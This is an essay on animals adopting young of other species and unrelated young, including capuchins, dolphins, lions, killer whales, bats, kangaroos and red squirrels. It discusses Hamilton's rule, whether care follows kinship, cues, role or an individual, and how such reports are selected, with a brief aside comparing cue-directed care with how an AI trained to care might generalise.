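# Adoption across species and what animal care is directed at

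## Care for another's young and the question of what it follows

Many birds and mammals care for young that are not their own, occasionally including young of another species. *Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane and colleagues, 2006) describes an infant marmoset that appeared in a group of wild capuchins in north-eastern Brazil in March 2004, clinging to an adult female. Capuchins of her species weigh about nine times as much as marmosets. Two capuchin females carried and mothered the infant, one after the other, and it stayed with the group for 14 months.

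Such a case is hard for evolutionary theory to explain because caring for young takes energy and time and can carry risks. Milk takes a great deal of energy to make, and *Why do lactating females nurse alien offspring?* (2002), a review of the subject, adds that nursing another's young raises the risk of passing on disease. A female vampire bat is pregnant with a single pup for five to seven months and nurses it until it is about nine months old, so a female who takes in an unrelated pup will presumably have fewer of her own, as Razik, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*. Caring for a niece or a grandson might still help a carer pass on her genes, since relatives share many of them, but the marmoset was not kin to the capuchins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines an organism's behavior as altruistic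 when it increases others' expected number of offspring and reduces its own. By that definition the capuchins look like altruists, though their sacrifice was perhaps small. Izar and colleagues think the carrier lost little, because the marmoset was light and people were putting out food for the group.

### Terms

Alloparental care is care that an animal gives to young that are not its genetic offspring. It can be slight. Razik and colleagues filmed a captive colony of vampire bats in Panama for four months. After one pup's mother died, another female groomed the pup noticeably more but did not go on to raise it.

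Adoption is lasting alloparental care in which the carer treats the young one as its own. Another female in that colony, whom the researchers called BD, groomed the same orphan, fed it regurgitated blood and began producing milk, though she had shown no sign of pregnancy. She was still nursing it when the study ended, nearly seven weeks after the mother's death. Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues (2021), in *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*, define adoption in much the same way, but *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* limits the word to exclusive care of young of the carer's own species, which would exclude the marmoset. The counts differ too. Razik and colleagues give 120 as the number of mammal species with reports of adoption, while the kangaroo paper gives "at least 120" for all alloparental care and calls adoption rare. It is safer to assume that fewer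 than 120 species adopt, since many animals groom or guard another's young without raising it.

Allonursing is the nursing of young that are not one's own. Lionesses do it, mostly when they have milk to spare and their own cubs need less of it. It may be part of an adoption, as it was with BD, or a mother may simply let a neighbour's young feed beside her own.

Riehl (2013), in *Evolutionary routes to non-kin cooperative breeding in birds*, defines cooperative breeding as a system in which some members of a social group help raise the offspring of others, often reproducing less themselves as a result. She adds that most such groups are families, though genetic studies have found unrelated immigrants in many of them. In the long-tailed tit, for example, a small European songbird, every pair tries to breed, predators destroy most of the nests, and some of the birds that fail late in the season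 feed the nestlings of another pair.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied the standard explanation of costly help in 1964. Selection favours helping when

rB > C

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the recipient's gain in reproductive success and C is the helper's loss. Relatedness is about 0.5 between parent and offspring or between full siblings, and near zero between strangers. A helper can therefore lose offspring and still leave more copies of its genes, provided that its relatives gain enough.

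*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates r and B using data from a population near Sheffield that had been studied since 1994. Genetic markers put the average relatedness (r) of a helper to the brood it fed at 0.16. This is low because a helper is typically related to only one of the parents, usually the father, and many are related to neither. The researchers measured the benefit (B) in sons that survived to join the breeding population, since most daughters leave the area. Each additional helper raised a male fledgling's chance of doing so by 6.2 percentage points. A brood averages 8.9 fledglings, of which 53% are male, so each helper adds about 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 ≈ 0.29 surviving males, and rB is roughly 0.16 × 0.29 ≈ 0.05. Fathers with helpers also work less and survive a little better, which adds slightly to the benefit. Helping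 lowers the helpers' own chance of survival, but Hatchwell and colleagues found that the small gains outweigh this loss.

In the same inequality, r is zero for a capuchin and a marmoset, so rB is zero however much the infant gains. The inequality then holds only if C is negative, meaning that the carer itself benefits in some way.

The marmoset case does not refute Hamilton's rule, though. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, stresses that r, B and C are population statistics defined for a trait, not for a single act. A readiness to carry small clinging infants could satisfy the rule over many generations in which nearly every such infant was the carer's own or a relative's, and still be present when the infant is a marmoset. Birch concedes to the rule's critics that in its most general form it is close to a tautology and predicts nothing by itself. He defends it as a way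 of sorting explanations, which is useful enough for a puzzle about adoption. If a trait reduces its bearer's number of offspring and still spreads, then either the benefits went to individuals who shared the relevant genes, or something other than selection, such as chance, caused the spread.

Relatedness alone does not explain which species nurse one another's young, even where relatives are plentiful. MacLeod and Lukas (2014), in *Revisiting non-offspring nursing*, compared wild mammals that live in groups and asked which of them regularly allonurse. Among species that do not breed cooperatively, 21 of 32 that bear litters did so, against 16 of 51 that bear one young at a time. Feeding an extra infant is less of a burden for a mother who already divides her milk among several. Average relatedness within the group did not predict allonursing, but the researchers had relatedness figures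 for only 31 of these species and 13 of the cooperative breeders. They also argue that where most females live among kin anyway, further differences in kinship may change the benefit very little. Kinship may therefore still set the conditions under which allonursing can evolve, while C, the cost to the nurse, may determine which species do it.

### Function and mechanism

The function of a behaviour is the reason selection favoured it, and its mechanism is whatever produces it in the animal now. Hamilton's rule concerns function, and much confusion about adoption comes from reading the rule as a description of the mechanism in the carer.

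The tits illustrate the difference between function and mechanism rather well. On the evidence above, the function of their helping is to benefit relatives. Its mechanism involves calls that the birds learn as they grow up and later use to tell kin from others. Such calls can be an imperfect guide to kinship, and a substantial proportion of helpers do feed unrelated broods. Hatchwell and colleagues do not establish whether those birds have made a mistake or are following some other rule, but nobody could have predicted their behaviour from the function alone.

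Adoption may arise in the same way. Razik and colleagues describe it as a possible by-product of parental care. If a common set of stimuli and hormones triggers parental behaviour, the mechanisms that help a mother care for her own pup may also respond to an orphan in dire need. An animal cautious enough never to respond to the wrong infant would sometimes fail to respond to its own, which is the worse error. Izar and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by the primatologist Dario Maestripieri, who sees the adoption of unrelated infants as a maladaptive consequence of mechanisms that evolved to bond mothers to their babies.

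Such care is usually called misdirected, meaning that it evolved to serve the carer's own offspring or relatives but goes to others without benefiting the carer's genes. The term is a judgement about evolutionary function. Nothing need have gone wrong inside the carer, which may find the experience as rewarding as raising its own infant. Nor can we tell from the term what the care was aimed at. A capuchin that responds to a certain way of clinging and one that responds to helplessness would both, under Hamilton's rule, have wasted their effort on the marmoset.

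### Four things that care might follow

Kin-directed care is aimed at relatives. Animals can't perceive relatedness directly, so they must rely on cues that usually accompany kinship. Their care is kin-directed only to the extent that it still goes to relatives when outward signs are misleading. Long-tailed tits come fairly close to this standard. After allowing for distance, researchers found that failed breeders that could help either kin or non-kin strongly preferred kin. Helpers also brought food more often to broods more closely related to them. In cross-species adoption, the recipient is clearly not a relative, whatever purpose the mechanism behind the care originally served.

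Cue-directed care goes to whatever shows certain perceptible features, or cues, such as a smell or the pitch of a cry. Izar had seen wild capuchins take an interest in the infants of two other kinds of monkey, muriquis and howlers, as one would expect if infants of many primates share the features that attract a capuchin.

Role-directed care follows the functional role of a dependent young animal that needs a carer, whatever it looks, sounds or smells like. Such a carer would accept a very odd-looking infant once it had registered, by whatever route, that the infant was helpless, and would lose interest in even a perfect dummy. This hypothesis is hard to establish because the carer has to detect need through its senses, so a skeptic can always propose that it was responding to some further cue. Varying the cues while the need stays the same is the way to answer this objection.

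Individual-directed care is directed at one particular animal the carer knows. The best example is the vampire bat BD, who adopted an orphaned pup. BD and the pup's mother came from sites 340 km apart and met only in captivity, where they became close partners. By the time the mother died, BD was her chief groomer and food donor. After the death, BD groomed the orphan for an average of 52 seconds an hour, compared with 0 to 4 seconds for the other juveniles in the colony, and none of the 20 other adult females increased her care nearly as much. The pup's need alone does not explain why only BD adopted it, since the other females were around the same orphan. But this was one adoption in one cage, and BD had already lived in captivity for almost two years, which may have made her readier to adopt.

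Caring for another's young does not require a prior bond with its family. *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate* describes a calf near Mikura Island, Japan, that was with a young female on all 18 days on which observers saw it after its mother's death. Five years of records showed no significant kinship or social tie between that female and the mother, which is evidence against kinship or old friendship as the trigger. The female may still have grown attached to the calf itself once she had it, and care that starts with a cue may well continue as care for an individual.

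### Cue and role

In a cross-species adoption, the care cannot be following kinship, and a previous bond is often easy to rule out. Cue and role are harder to separate because an animal that cries like an infant normally is one. The table lists the combinations and what each hypothesis predicts for them.

| | Role filled (a dependent young one needs a carer) | Role not filled (nothing there needs a carer) |
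|---|---|---|
| Cue present | The carer's own infant, or the adopted marmoset. Both hypotheses predict care. | A lifelike dummy or a recording of a cry. Only the cue hypothesis predicts care. |
| Cue absent | A helpless infant without the usual look, sound or smell. Only the role hypothesis predicts care. | A healthy adult stranger. Neither hypothesis predicts care. |

The marmoset belongs in the top-left cell. It was a real infant, no more than two months old when it joined the group, and it depended on being carried. It also clung to its carrier without support, as young capuchins do, and Izar and colleagues argue that its behaviour must have been similar enough to a capuchin infant's for the adoption to succeed. The review *Close encounters of the friendly kind* lists only one other adoption across genera (the grouping one step above species), and it belongs in the same cell. *Cross-genus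 adoptions in delphinids* (Carzon, Delfour and colleagues, 2019) reports that a bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia took on a calf, presumably of a melon-headed whale, while she was mothering one that was presumably her own. A whale calf that swims beside a dolphin is both needy and calf-like. More cases of this kind would fall in the same cell, so they could not separate cue from role.

The evidence has to come from cases where a young animal's cues and its need for care are separated, and natural events seldom separate them cleanly. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes an adult female who cared for another female's infant for a full day and went on carrying the body after it died. A corpse needs no carer but keeps much of an infant's appearance, so she seems to have responded to the cues without the need. Yet the body had lost its voice and movement,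 and ape mothers also carry their own dead infants, so attachment to that one infant might explain it as well. The marmoset is an equally unclear case of the opposite kind. One day in January 2005 it was apparently alone for five hours and called for many minutes on end while the capuchins cracked nuts and made no visible response. It may have needed care without giving the right cue. But it was at least ten months old by then, long past the age at which its species normally becomes independent, and at other times its second foster mother did fetch it when it fell behind and called insistently.

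The same ambiguity matters to a dispute about AI. Suppose an AI system acquires some care for people through training, as capuchins acquired their care for infants through ancestry. If that care follows cues, then something that only resembles a person, such as a simulated character with the right turns of phrase, might satisfy it as well as a real person would, and more easily. If it follows the role, the care should stay with people who actually have needs, even in circumstances unlike any in training. Optimists can cite the capuchins because their care reached an infant quite foreign to their evolutionary past, while pessimists can cite them because that care went to a lookalike.

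## Establishing that an animal has adopted an unrelated young one

Anyone who cites the capuchins, whether in hope or in alarm, is relying on a report about wild animals, and such reports vary widely in quality. Five questions help to assess them.

1. What care did observers see, and for how long?
2. Are the carer and the young one unrelated?
3. How did the carer come by it?
4. Were the animals wild or captive?
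5. How many opportunities to give such care went untaken?

Duration is the first test, because almost any friendly contact looks like adoption in a photograph. Tokuyama and colleagues, who study wild bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, call an adoption permanent only when a carer has kept an infant close, carried it on long journeys and shared a night nest with it for more than two months. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but this one excludes many famous photographed cases. The kind of care also matters. Nursing is strong evidence of adoption, whereas two animals that swim side by side may only be playing.

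It is usually obvious that animals of different species are unrelated. Within one species, appearance tells us little, and it usually takes DNA to settle the matter. How the carer got the infant helps show whether she was responding to need. A stolen infant, unlike an orphan, already had a carer, as did the antelope calves that a lioness in Kenya's Samburu reserve repeatedly took. Captivity changes how animals behave, but it also lets people watch them closely. The hardest thing to find out is how often animals could have adopted and didn't, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether a case shows a common disposition or a freak event.

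### Wild animals with young of another species

There is good evidence that the marmoset's care lasted, because the people who put out food for the capuchins saw the group several times a week and noted who was carrying the marmoset. Izar and colleagues also compared its care with that of a young capuchin, which is rare in this literature. The capuchin had appeared as a newborn on the same day in March 2004 as the marmoset. For eight days in January 2005, an observer recorded every 30 seconds, in ten-minute samples, what each animal was doing and who was near it. The two received equivalent amounts of maternal care. By then, however, both were about ten months old and mostly travelled by themselves, so the comparison covers only the end of the care and not the months when the marmoset most needed carrying.

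The evidence that the marmoset drank capuchin milk is weaker. A photograph from June 2004 shows a capuchin holding the marmoset in the nursing position but does not prove that it was drinking. Dendê, the female who took over in July, had no living offspring younger than about three years and probably had no milk. Observers still saw the marmoset in a nursing position with her about once in 42 hours of watching, and saw her go to retrieve it about six times. Her predecessor, Chiquinha, had conceived a few weeks before she stopped carrying the marmoset, and gave birth in January.

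Nobody knows how the marmoset reached the group. Wild marmosets live within the capuchins' range, but they usually keep to forest patches on the plain and in wetlands, while the capuchins spend most of their time in the hills. In other regions capuchins eat small monkeys, including marmosets, so the infant could have survived an attack on its family, though no one saw such an attack.

Besides the small burden on the carrier, Izar and colleagues point to the capuchins' attraction to infants and to the tolerance that lets their young scrounge food from adults. These conditions make adoption possible, but capuchins commonly show attraction and tolerance and rarely adopt across genera. The researchers draw no strong conclusions because they had no comparable case to examine. The marmoset, by then nearly adult, came to the feeding site alone on three days at the end of April 2005, and nobody saw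 it after 3 May.

A comparable case began eight years after the paper at Rangiroa Atoll in French Polynesia, where a non-governmental group had been studying about 30 bottlenose dolphins since 2009. Akst (2019), in *Bottlenose Dolphin Adopts Whale Calf of Another Species*, reports that a former collaborator, diving in November 2014, noticed a mother with her calf and a smaller animal with a blunt beak, and that the biologist Pamela Carzon first saw the trio herself the following April. The smaller animal, a male, stayed until April 2018, about three years and five months, although Tennenhouse (2019), writing for National Geographic, gives "nearly three years". Observers twice saw the mother nurse him. This is a stronger case than the marmoset's in both duration and evidence of nursing.

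Carzon and colleagues call the calf a "presumed" melon-headed whale because they identified it by its rounded head, short beak, pointed flippers and markings. According to ScienceAlert, they had no genetic data, so they could not entirely rule out a hybrid between a dolphin and a whale. If the calf was a hybrid whose father came from the foster mother's community of 30, it might have been related to her. The calf's appearance makes this unlikely, but a skin sample would have settled the question.

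It is unknown how the calf lost his mother. Female bottlenose dolphins sometimes take calves of other species for hours or days, typically after failing to raise one of their own. This female already had a newborn, so the researchers doubt that she stole the calf, but another female may have stolen him and then lost or abandoned him. *Juvenile melon-headed whale among common bottlenose dolphins*, an earlier message from Carzon to fellow researchers, reports that these dolphins had associated with calves of other species before. Something about that community or its waters may therefore make such encounters frequent.

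Carzon and colleagues attribute the adoption to the mother's inexperience (the calf beside her was her first), her personality and the persistence of the young whale, which kept initiating contact. The evidence for her easygoing personality is that she was already well known for tolerating scuba divers. Kirsty MacLeod, the behavioural ecologist whose comparison of allonursing species was discussed earlier, suggested to Tennenhouse that the young whale happened to arrive while the mother was bonding with her own calf. All of these explanations fit, but a single case can't rule any of them out.

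The outcome was worse than the early news stories implied. The adoptee repeatedly pushed the mother's own calf out of its place beneath her belly, and that calf disappeared at about a year and a half old, well before the usual age of weaning. The researchers suggest that the competition may have left it with too little care, though they don't know whether it died. In April 2018 a witness found the adoptee stranded with deep wounds on his head. People returned him to the sea and never saw him again. Carzon told Baleines en direct, a Canadian website about whales, that the description of the wounds reminded her team of bottlenose dolphin bites.

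Two cases of lionesses nursing leopard cubs differ mainly in how long people watched them. In July 2017 a visitor to the Ngorongoro area of Tanzania photographed a lioness with young cubs of her own nursing a leopard cub, but the pictures record only one day. In the Gir forest of western India, a lioness with two cubs kept a leopard cub for about six weeks, nursing it and letting it eat from her kills, according to a 2020 paper in *Ecosphere*. The cub then died, apparently of a birth defect. Six weeks is too short to satisfy the bonobo researchers' rule, but the lioness had not given the cub up when it died, and treating it as her own for that long is reasonable grounds for calling it an adoption. The Tanzanian lioness may have been starting to adopt her leopard cub too, or she may have driven it off the next morning.

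Humpback dolphins appear repeatedly in the records. *Alloparental care of a bottlenose and common dolphin calf*, by Conry, De Bruyn and colleagues, describes a female off the Garden Route of South Africa that cared for calves of two other species. Another female, in the lagoon of Mayotte in the Mozambique Channel, associated with several spinner dolphin calves. Kiszka's request for similar records, *Inter-species calf kidnapping/adoption in marine mammals*, leaves open whether she adopted or stole each calf. When one female does this several times, the explanation may lie in her rather than in any particular calf. A calf found among adults of another species may also still have its mother. Live Science's *Pink dolphins spotted with baby from completely different species in 'mystery' encounter* reports an Irrawaddy dolphin calf in a group of humpback dolphins in Cambodia, where its own mother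 was probably swimming with it.

### Killer whales and pilot whale calves

The newest cross-species reports come from Iceland, and they show how little a short sighting can establish. In August 2021 whale watchers near the Snæfellsnes peninsula saw an emaciated newborn pilot whale in the slipstream of a female killer whale known as Sædís. Dalhousie University's *Killer whale observed caring for pilot whale in remarkable first* (2023) sets out the argument that this was care. The calf swam in echelon position, close against the adult's side, where her movement helps pull it along. This saves the calf effort but makes the adult work a good deal harder. No other pilot whales were around. Nobody had seen Sædís with a calf of her own in a study from 2011 to 2022, and the lack of one might have given her a motive to find one. The researchers think that she may have taken this calf, or come across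 it after its group had left it behind.

The sighting lasted 21 minutes. When Sædís was seen again a year later, the calf was not with her. She had no known calf of her own, so she probably had no milk, and a newborn that was already starving could not have lived long without it.

Baumgartner, Selbmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales*, describe two more encounters off the south coast. On 23 June 2022 they spent nearly three hours with a group of 11 killer whales that had a newborn pilot whale with them. The calf occasionally swam in echelon, but in most of the clips that show it, a killer whale comes up right behind it, seemingly nudging it to the surface, and the calf often slaps its tail in response. On 20 June 2023 another calf swam repeatedly beside an adult female for about half an hour. Then the group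 sped up, the calf moved ahead of the others as though to get away, and a killer whale lifted it out of the water. The researchers met the same group the next morning without the calf.

Baumgartner and colleagues' strongest evidence against a quick verdict comes from the Southern Residents, fish-eating killer whales in the North Pacific. These whales harass porpoises and often kill them without eating them, and while doing so they also swim in echelon with the porpoise and carry it on their backs or heads. Echelon swimming is therefore compatible with both care and rough treatment, yet the argument that Sædís adopted a calf relies heavily on it. Baumgartner and colleagues consider play, hunting practice and misplaced care as motives, but don't choose among them because they saw neither the beginning nor the end of either encounter.

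The researchers did look for the calves' own groups. In 2022 an underwater microphone picked up no pilot whales within a day of the encounter. In 2023 it recorded them until about two and a half hours before the researchers arrived and again about seven hours after they left, so that calf's relatives may have been close by. According to Scientific American's *Friend or Food*, the three sightings from 2021 to 2023 involved different calves and different pods. The behaviour, whether or not it is adoption, is therefore not limited to one unusual female.

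The table sets out the better-described wild cases. By the definition of adoption as lasting care, only the upper three qualify.

| Carer and young one | Time together | What observers saw | Carer's own young | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two capuchins and a marmoset (Izar and colleagues) | March 2004 to May 2005 | Carrying, fetching, nursing position | One gave birth in January 2005; the other's youngest was about three | Vanished when nearly adult |
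| Bottlenose dolphin and presumed melon-headed whale (Carzon and colleagues) | November 2014 to April 2018 | Nursing, constant company | A calf slightly older than the adoptee; it vanished at about 18 months | Stranded with wounds; not seen after release |
| Gir lioness and leopard cub | About six weeks | Nursing, sharing of kills | Two cubs | Cub died |
| Ngorongoro lioness and leopard cub | One day, July 2017 | Nursing | Young cubs | Unknown |
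| Killer whale Sædís and pilot whale calf (Dalhousie University) | 21 minutes, August 2021 | Echelon swimming | None known | Calf absent a year later |
| Killer whale groups and pilot whale calves (Baumgartner and colleagues) | Nearly three hours in June 2022; about one hour in June 2023 | Echelon swimming, nudging, lifting | Juveniles in both groups | Neither calf seen again |

### Darwin's baboon

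Stories of captive animals are older and more plentiful. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin retells several from the German zoologist Alfred Brehm, who kept monkeys in North Africa. Darwin writes that orphan monkeys there were "always adopted" by others of both sexes. One female baboon adopted young monkeys of other species and also stole puppies and kittens, which she carried about continually. When a kitten scratched her, she examined its feet and bit off the claws. A critic doubted that this was possible, so Darwin tried it on a kitten nearly five weeks old and found that he could easily grip its claws with his teeth.

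Darwin's experiment showed that a baboon could have bitten off a kitten's claws. If Brehm's story is true, a female baboon's interest in infants can extend to a kitten, whose face, feet and voice differ from a baboon's. That single case would be enough to refute the idea that female baboons take an interest only in infant baboons.

Darwin's account of Brehm's baboon, who carried about puppies and kittens, does not show how often a wild baboon would do this, or whether she was responding to the young animals' need. She had food and safety, and people kept puppies and kittens within her reach. She stole them, so they presumably had mothers. She did not share food with them, which surprised Brehm because his monkeys divided everything fairly with their own young. When a kitten scratched her, she bit off its claws. Darwin offers this as a sign of intelligence, but one could equally read it as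 a carer's persistence with a difficult infant or as self-defence.

Studies of captive animals can show what carers will accept when people arrange the meeting. Izar and colleagues point out that adoption is rather common among captive primates, and that people have deliberately placed infants of one macaque or marmoset species with mothers of another. The kangaroo researchers mention similar work with marsupials, whose females readily accept another species' pouch young if it is about the age of the one it replaces. Conservationists rely on this to raise rare species. Fieldwork is needed to learn how often such meetings would happen without help, and how they would end.

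### Adoption within a species

When carer and infant belong to the same species, an adoption can go unnoticed. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that 11 of 326 juveniles (3%) sampled between 2008 and 2013 in a national park in Victoria, Australia, had a foster mother. Researchers spotted eight of these adoptions because they had marked the animals and saw young in the wrong pouch or suckling from the wrong female. The other three pairs looked ordinary and were identified only by DNA testing.

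The test compares short stretches of DNA whose length varies between individuals. A young kangaroo inherits one copy of each stretch from its mother, so a true mother and her offspring should match at every one. The researchers used nine. All 321 biological pairs matched at all nine, and their average relatedness was 0.48, close to the expected 0.5. The foster pairs mismatched at two to seven, and their average relatedness was −0.03, which indicates that the foster mothers were not raising close relatives such as nieces. Relatedness is measured relative to the population, so unrelated animals can fall slightly below zero.

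Nobody saw how the kangaroos got the wrong young. Four of the adoptions were exchanges, in which two mothers ended up with each other's offspring. In at least three others, the female's own young disappeared afterwards. The researchers speculate that the mix-ups happened in moments of alarm. A female normally sniffs a young one before letting it into her pouch and repels strangers, but she may skip the check when she is about to flee, and a stranger may take on her smell once inside. Adoptions were more frequent in years when more females had large pouch young, which is consistent with the adoptions being accidental.

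The same study also recorded orphans that were not adopted. Twelve young lost their mothers at 12 to 17 months, when kangaroos still suckle, and none found a foster mother. Adult females were generally aggressive towards them. This is evidence against the idea that kangaroos care for whichever young need it, although the comparison is imperfect, since most of the adopted young were between 7 and 11 months old and still using a pouch. The sample is also small. If one orphan in five were normally adopted, all twelve would still go unadopted about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

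DNA can also complicate the meaning of "unrelated". *A Unique Case of Adoption in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a female in the Qinling Mountains of China who gave birth on 3 April 2020 and was carrying and nursing two infants fifteen days later. These monkeys live in troops made up of many units, each with one male and several females. DNA from hair samples showed that the additional infant was unrelated to her. Its mother belonged to another unit, but its father was the male of her own unit. Her own infant had been fathered by a bachelor from outside the unit. She cared for both infants equally, and the fostering lasted seven months.

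Zhao and colleagues suggest that the female may have raised the male's offspring as a strategy to win protection for her own, since dominant males of this species sometimes kill infants they have not fathered. The parentage makes this possible, but it does not show that she knew who had fathered either infant, and nobody observed the transfer. A simpler reading is that a first-time mother who rarely held her baby lost it to a female with fresh milk. *Evidence of Allomaternal Nursing across One-Male Units in the Yunnan Snub-Nosed Monkey* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2012) reports a case of nursing across units in a related species without such a strategic explanation.

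The bonobo adoptions also crossed group boundaries. In April 2019 Tokuyama and colleagues found that Marie, a female with two dependent daughters, was also carrying an infant of about two and a half. They compared the colour pattern on its feet and the shape of its face with old photographs and recognised it as Flora, whose mother had visited a neighbouring group in 2017. In October, Chio, an old female from another group, appeared with a three-year-old whose origin remains unknown. A year later both infants were alive and still in their foster mothers' care.

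The carer and infant had different types of mitochondrial DNA in both cases. This DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so they were not related through the female line, though they could have been related through fathers. Marie groomed her adoptee, Flora, less than her own daughters: of 96 grooming records, 53 and 30 were of the daughters and 13 of Flora. Flora suckled at least 15 times. Chio was probably past childbearing, and the infant that took her nipple may have done so only for comfort. Tokuyama and colleagues reject mistaken identity because captive bonobos can tell members of their own group from outsiders. They point instead to the species' attraction to infants and tolerance of strangers. Nobody knows whether Flora's mother was still alive, so Marie may have rescued an orphan or kept a visitor's infant.

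It is safe to infer from the distance between capture sites that the vampire bat BD was unrelated to the pup she adopted. Razik and colleagues had cameras running before the mother fell ill, so they know how BD came to adopt the pup, which is not known for the other cases here. They could also see that the other females did not adopt it. But the bats were captive, which may have affected their behavior. The one other female who groomed the orphan noticeably more was also the only other bat in the colony who had shared BD's earlier time in a cage. In an older captive colony, females also adopted pups whose mothers had died in transport, but the zoologist who kept it did not report how many. A biologist who spent over 400 hours watching wild vampire bats never saw one nurse another's pup, but orphans are rare in the wild, so he may have had no chance to.

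### The missing refusals

Observers, editors and readers have selected the published cases of adoption for being striking. If a lone calf approached a dolphin and she swam on, the event would last a few seconds, might go unseen, and would lead to no film or paper. Journalists on several continents would write about her if she kept the calf. Describing each published case carefully does not correct this bias.

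*When a Monkey Adopts a Marmoset*, a newsletter from Primatology.net, presents a compilation of 427 recorded cases of primates interacting with other species, including grooming dogs and carrying squirrels. The compilation shows how varied such behaviour is, but even a large collection of cases does not show how often it occurs. Calculating a rate would require knowing, for example, how many squirrels primates had met and ignored, chased or eaten.

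Observers miss adoptions too. The review *Close encounters of the friendly kind* argues that peaceful contacts between primate groups are easier to overlook than fights. Live Science's *Orca appears to adopt (or abduct) a baby pilot whale* reports that the crew of the boat that met Sædís took the pilot whale for the smallest killer whale calf they had ever seen, until the spotter, Marie-Thérèse Mrusczok, corrected them. Without her, they might have logged a mother and calf. Missed adoptions lead to underestimates of how many adoptions happen, while unrecorded refusals lead to overestimates of how often a meeting results in one, so the two errors do not cancel out.

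Selection affects the explanations as well as the counts. Carzon and colleagues emphasize the young whale's persistence, and Izar and colleagues the marmoset's ability to cling unaided. Both explanations are plausible, but an infant that gave up or fell off would not have lived long enough to be recorded. We should therefore expect every recorded adoptee to be persistent, even if most persistent infants are refused. The dolphin's personality raises a similar worry, because her ease with divers may have made her a willing foster mother but also made her easy to film.

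Reviewing all the observations partly helps to establish whether an animal has adopted a young one. IMPRS-QBEE's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* reports that researchers on the Panamanian island of Jicarón first thought a capuchin carrying a baby howler monkey had adopted it. When they went through all their camera images, they found four infants, nearly all with the same young male. A better method is to start with the young rather than with apparent adoptions. The kangaroo researchers did this by marking the young and following every known orphan. Nobody has a comparable list of young animals for cross-species cases in the wild.

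This gap in the record matters most for deciding whether care is directed at particular cues or at the role of an infant in need. When a capable carer neglects a needy infant that smells or sounds wrong, the event tends to go unrecorded. The published cases may therefore make animals' care look more responsive to need, and less dependent on cues, than it is.

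## Checking whether the carer benefits

The carer may benefit even from a well-documented adoption. If she gains through her relatives, returned favours or practice, selection could have shaped her behaviour for such cases, and there is no mistake to explain. If she gains nothing, her care probably evolved for a different use, and it makes sense to ask what about the infant led her to care for it anyway.

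Most mammals known to adopt live in groups of kin, according to *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010), which cites Riedman's early review, *The evolution of alloparental care and adoption in mammals and birds* (1982). This makes it hard to measure what the carer gains. In a family group almost any orphan within reach is a relative, so an animal that adopted at random would still seem to favour kin, and an extra group member may be useful whoever its parents were.

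Roulin's 2002 review of allonursing, *Why do lactating females nurse alien offspring?*, weighed the competing hypotheses against the evidence. Roulin's later paper, *The neuroendocrine function of allosuckling*, lists five: help to kin, reciprocity, practice at mothering, getting rid of surplus milk, and misdirected care. It adds that little evidence supported any of them and that they are not mutually exclusive. Work on adoption often raises two more hypotheses, that the carer gains from a larger group or that she or he gains socially or in mating.

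### Help to relatives

If Hamilton's rule explains adoption, adopters should refuse strangers and take relatives only when their own young would not lose too much. Red squirrels in the Yukon, in north-western Canada, are a good test because they live alone, so an adopter is unlikely to gain an ally or a bigger group from an extra squirrel. Gorrell and colleagues recorded 54,785 squirrel behaviours over 19 years. Excluding matings and interactions within families, only 307 were physical interactions between adults, all of them chases.

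The researchers followed 2,230 litters and found five adoptions in which they knew the ancestry of both the young animal and its foster mother. In four, they saw tagged juveniles, 43 to 63 days old, nursing from or nesting with another female. They noticed the fifth when they opened a nest and found a 20.6-gram pup among littermates that averaged 13.7 grams. Its DNA matched a pup they had sampled in a neighbouring nest six days earlier. A pup that young could not have made the trip by itself, so the foster mother probably fetched it.

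Each orphan had between two and four lactating females close enough to adopt it, and only one of them was kin, meaning a relatedness of at least 0.125 through the female line. If adoption were random among these females, the chance that all five adopters would be kin is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 1%. Another 29 litters lost their mother while a possible foster mother lived nearby, and no female adopted any of their young. Only two of these litters had a relative among the possible foster mothers.

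To apply Hamilton's rule, Gorrell and colleagues needed to know how much an extra pup harms the rest of a litter. They used 753 yearly records of 502 females to estimate the chance that a pup survives to the next spring, given the size of its litter. Working back from their results, that chance is about 0.35 for a pup on its own and falls by about 0.035 with each littermate. Call it P(x) for a litter of x. The benefit to an orphan that joins x pups is then

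b = P(x + 1)

and the cost to the foster mother is

c = 0.5 × x × [P(x) − P(x + 1)]

The factor 0.5 is the mother's relatedness to her own pups, and it discounts their losses just as r discounts the orphan's gain. For a mother of two, each pup loses about 0.035, so c is 0.5 × 2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.035. The orphan's chance in a litter of three is about 0.283 and r is 0.125, so rb is also about 0.035.

| Foster mother's own litter | r | b | rb | c | rb − c | Adopted? |
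|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None left (one case) | 0.125 | 0.353 | 0.044 | 0 | +0.044 | Yes |
| None left (one case) | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0.088 | 0 | +0.088 | Yes |
| Two pups (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.283 | 0.0353 | 0.0351 | +0.0002 | Yes |
| Four pups (one case) | 0.368 | 0.212 | 0.078 | 0.070 | +0.008 | Yes |
| Three pups (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.247 | 0.031 | 0.053 | −0.022 | No |

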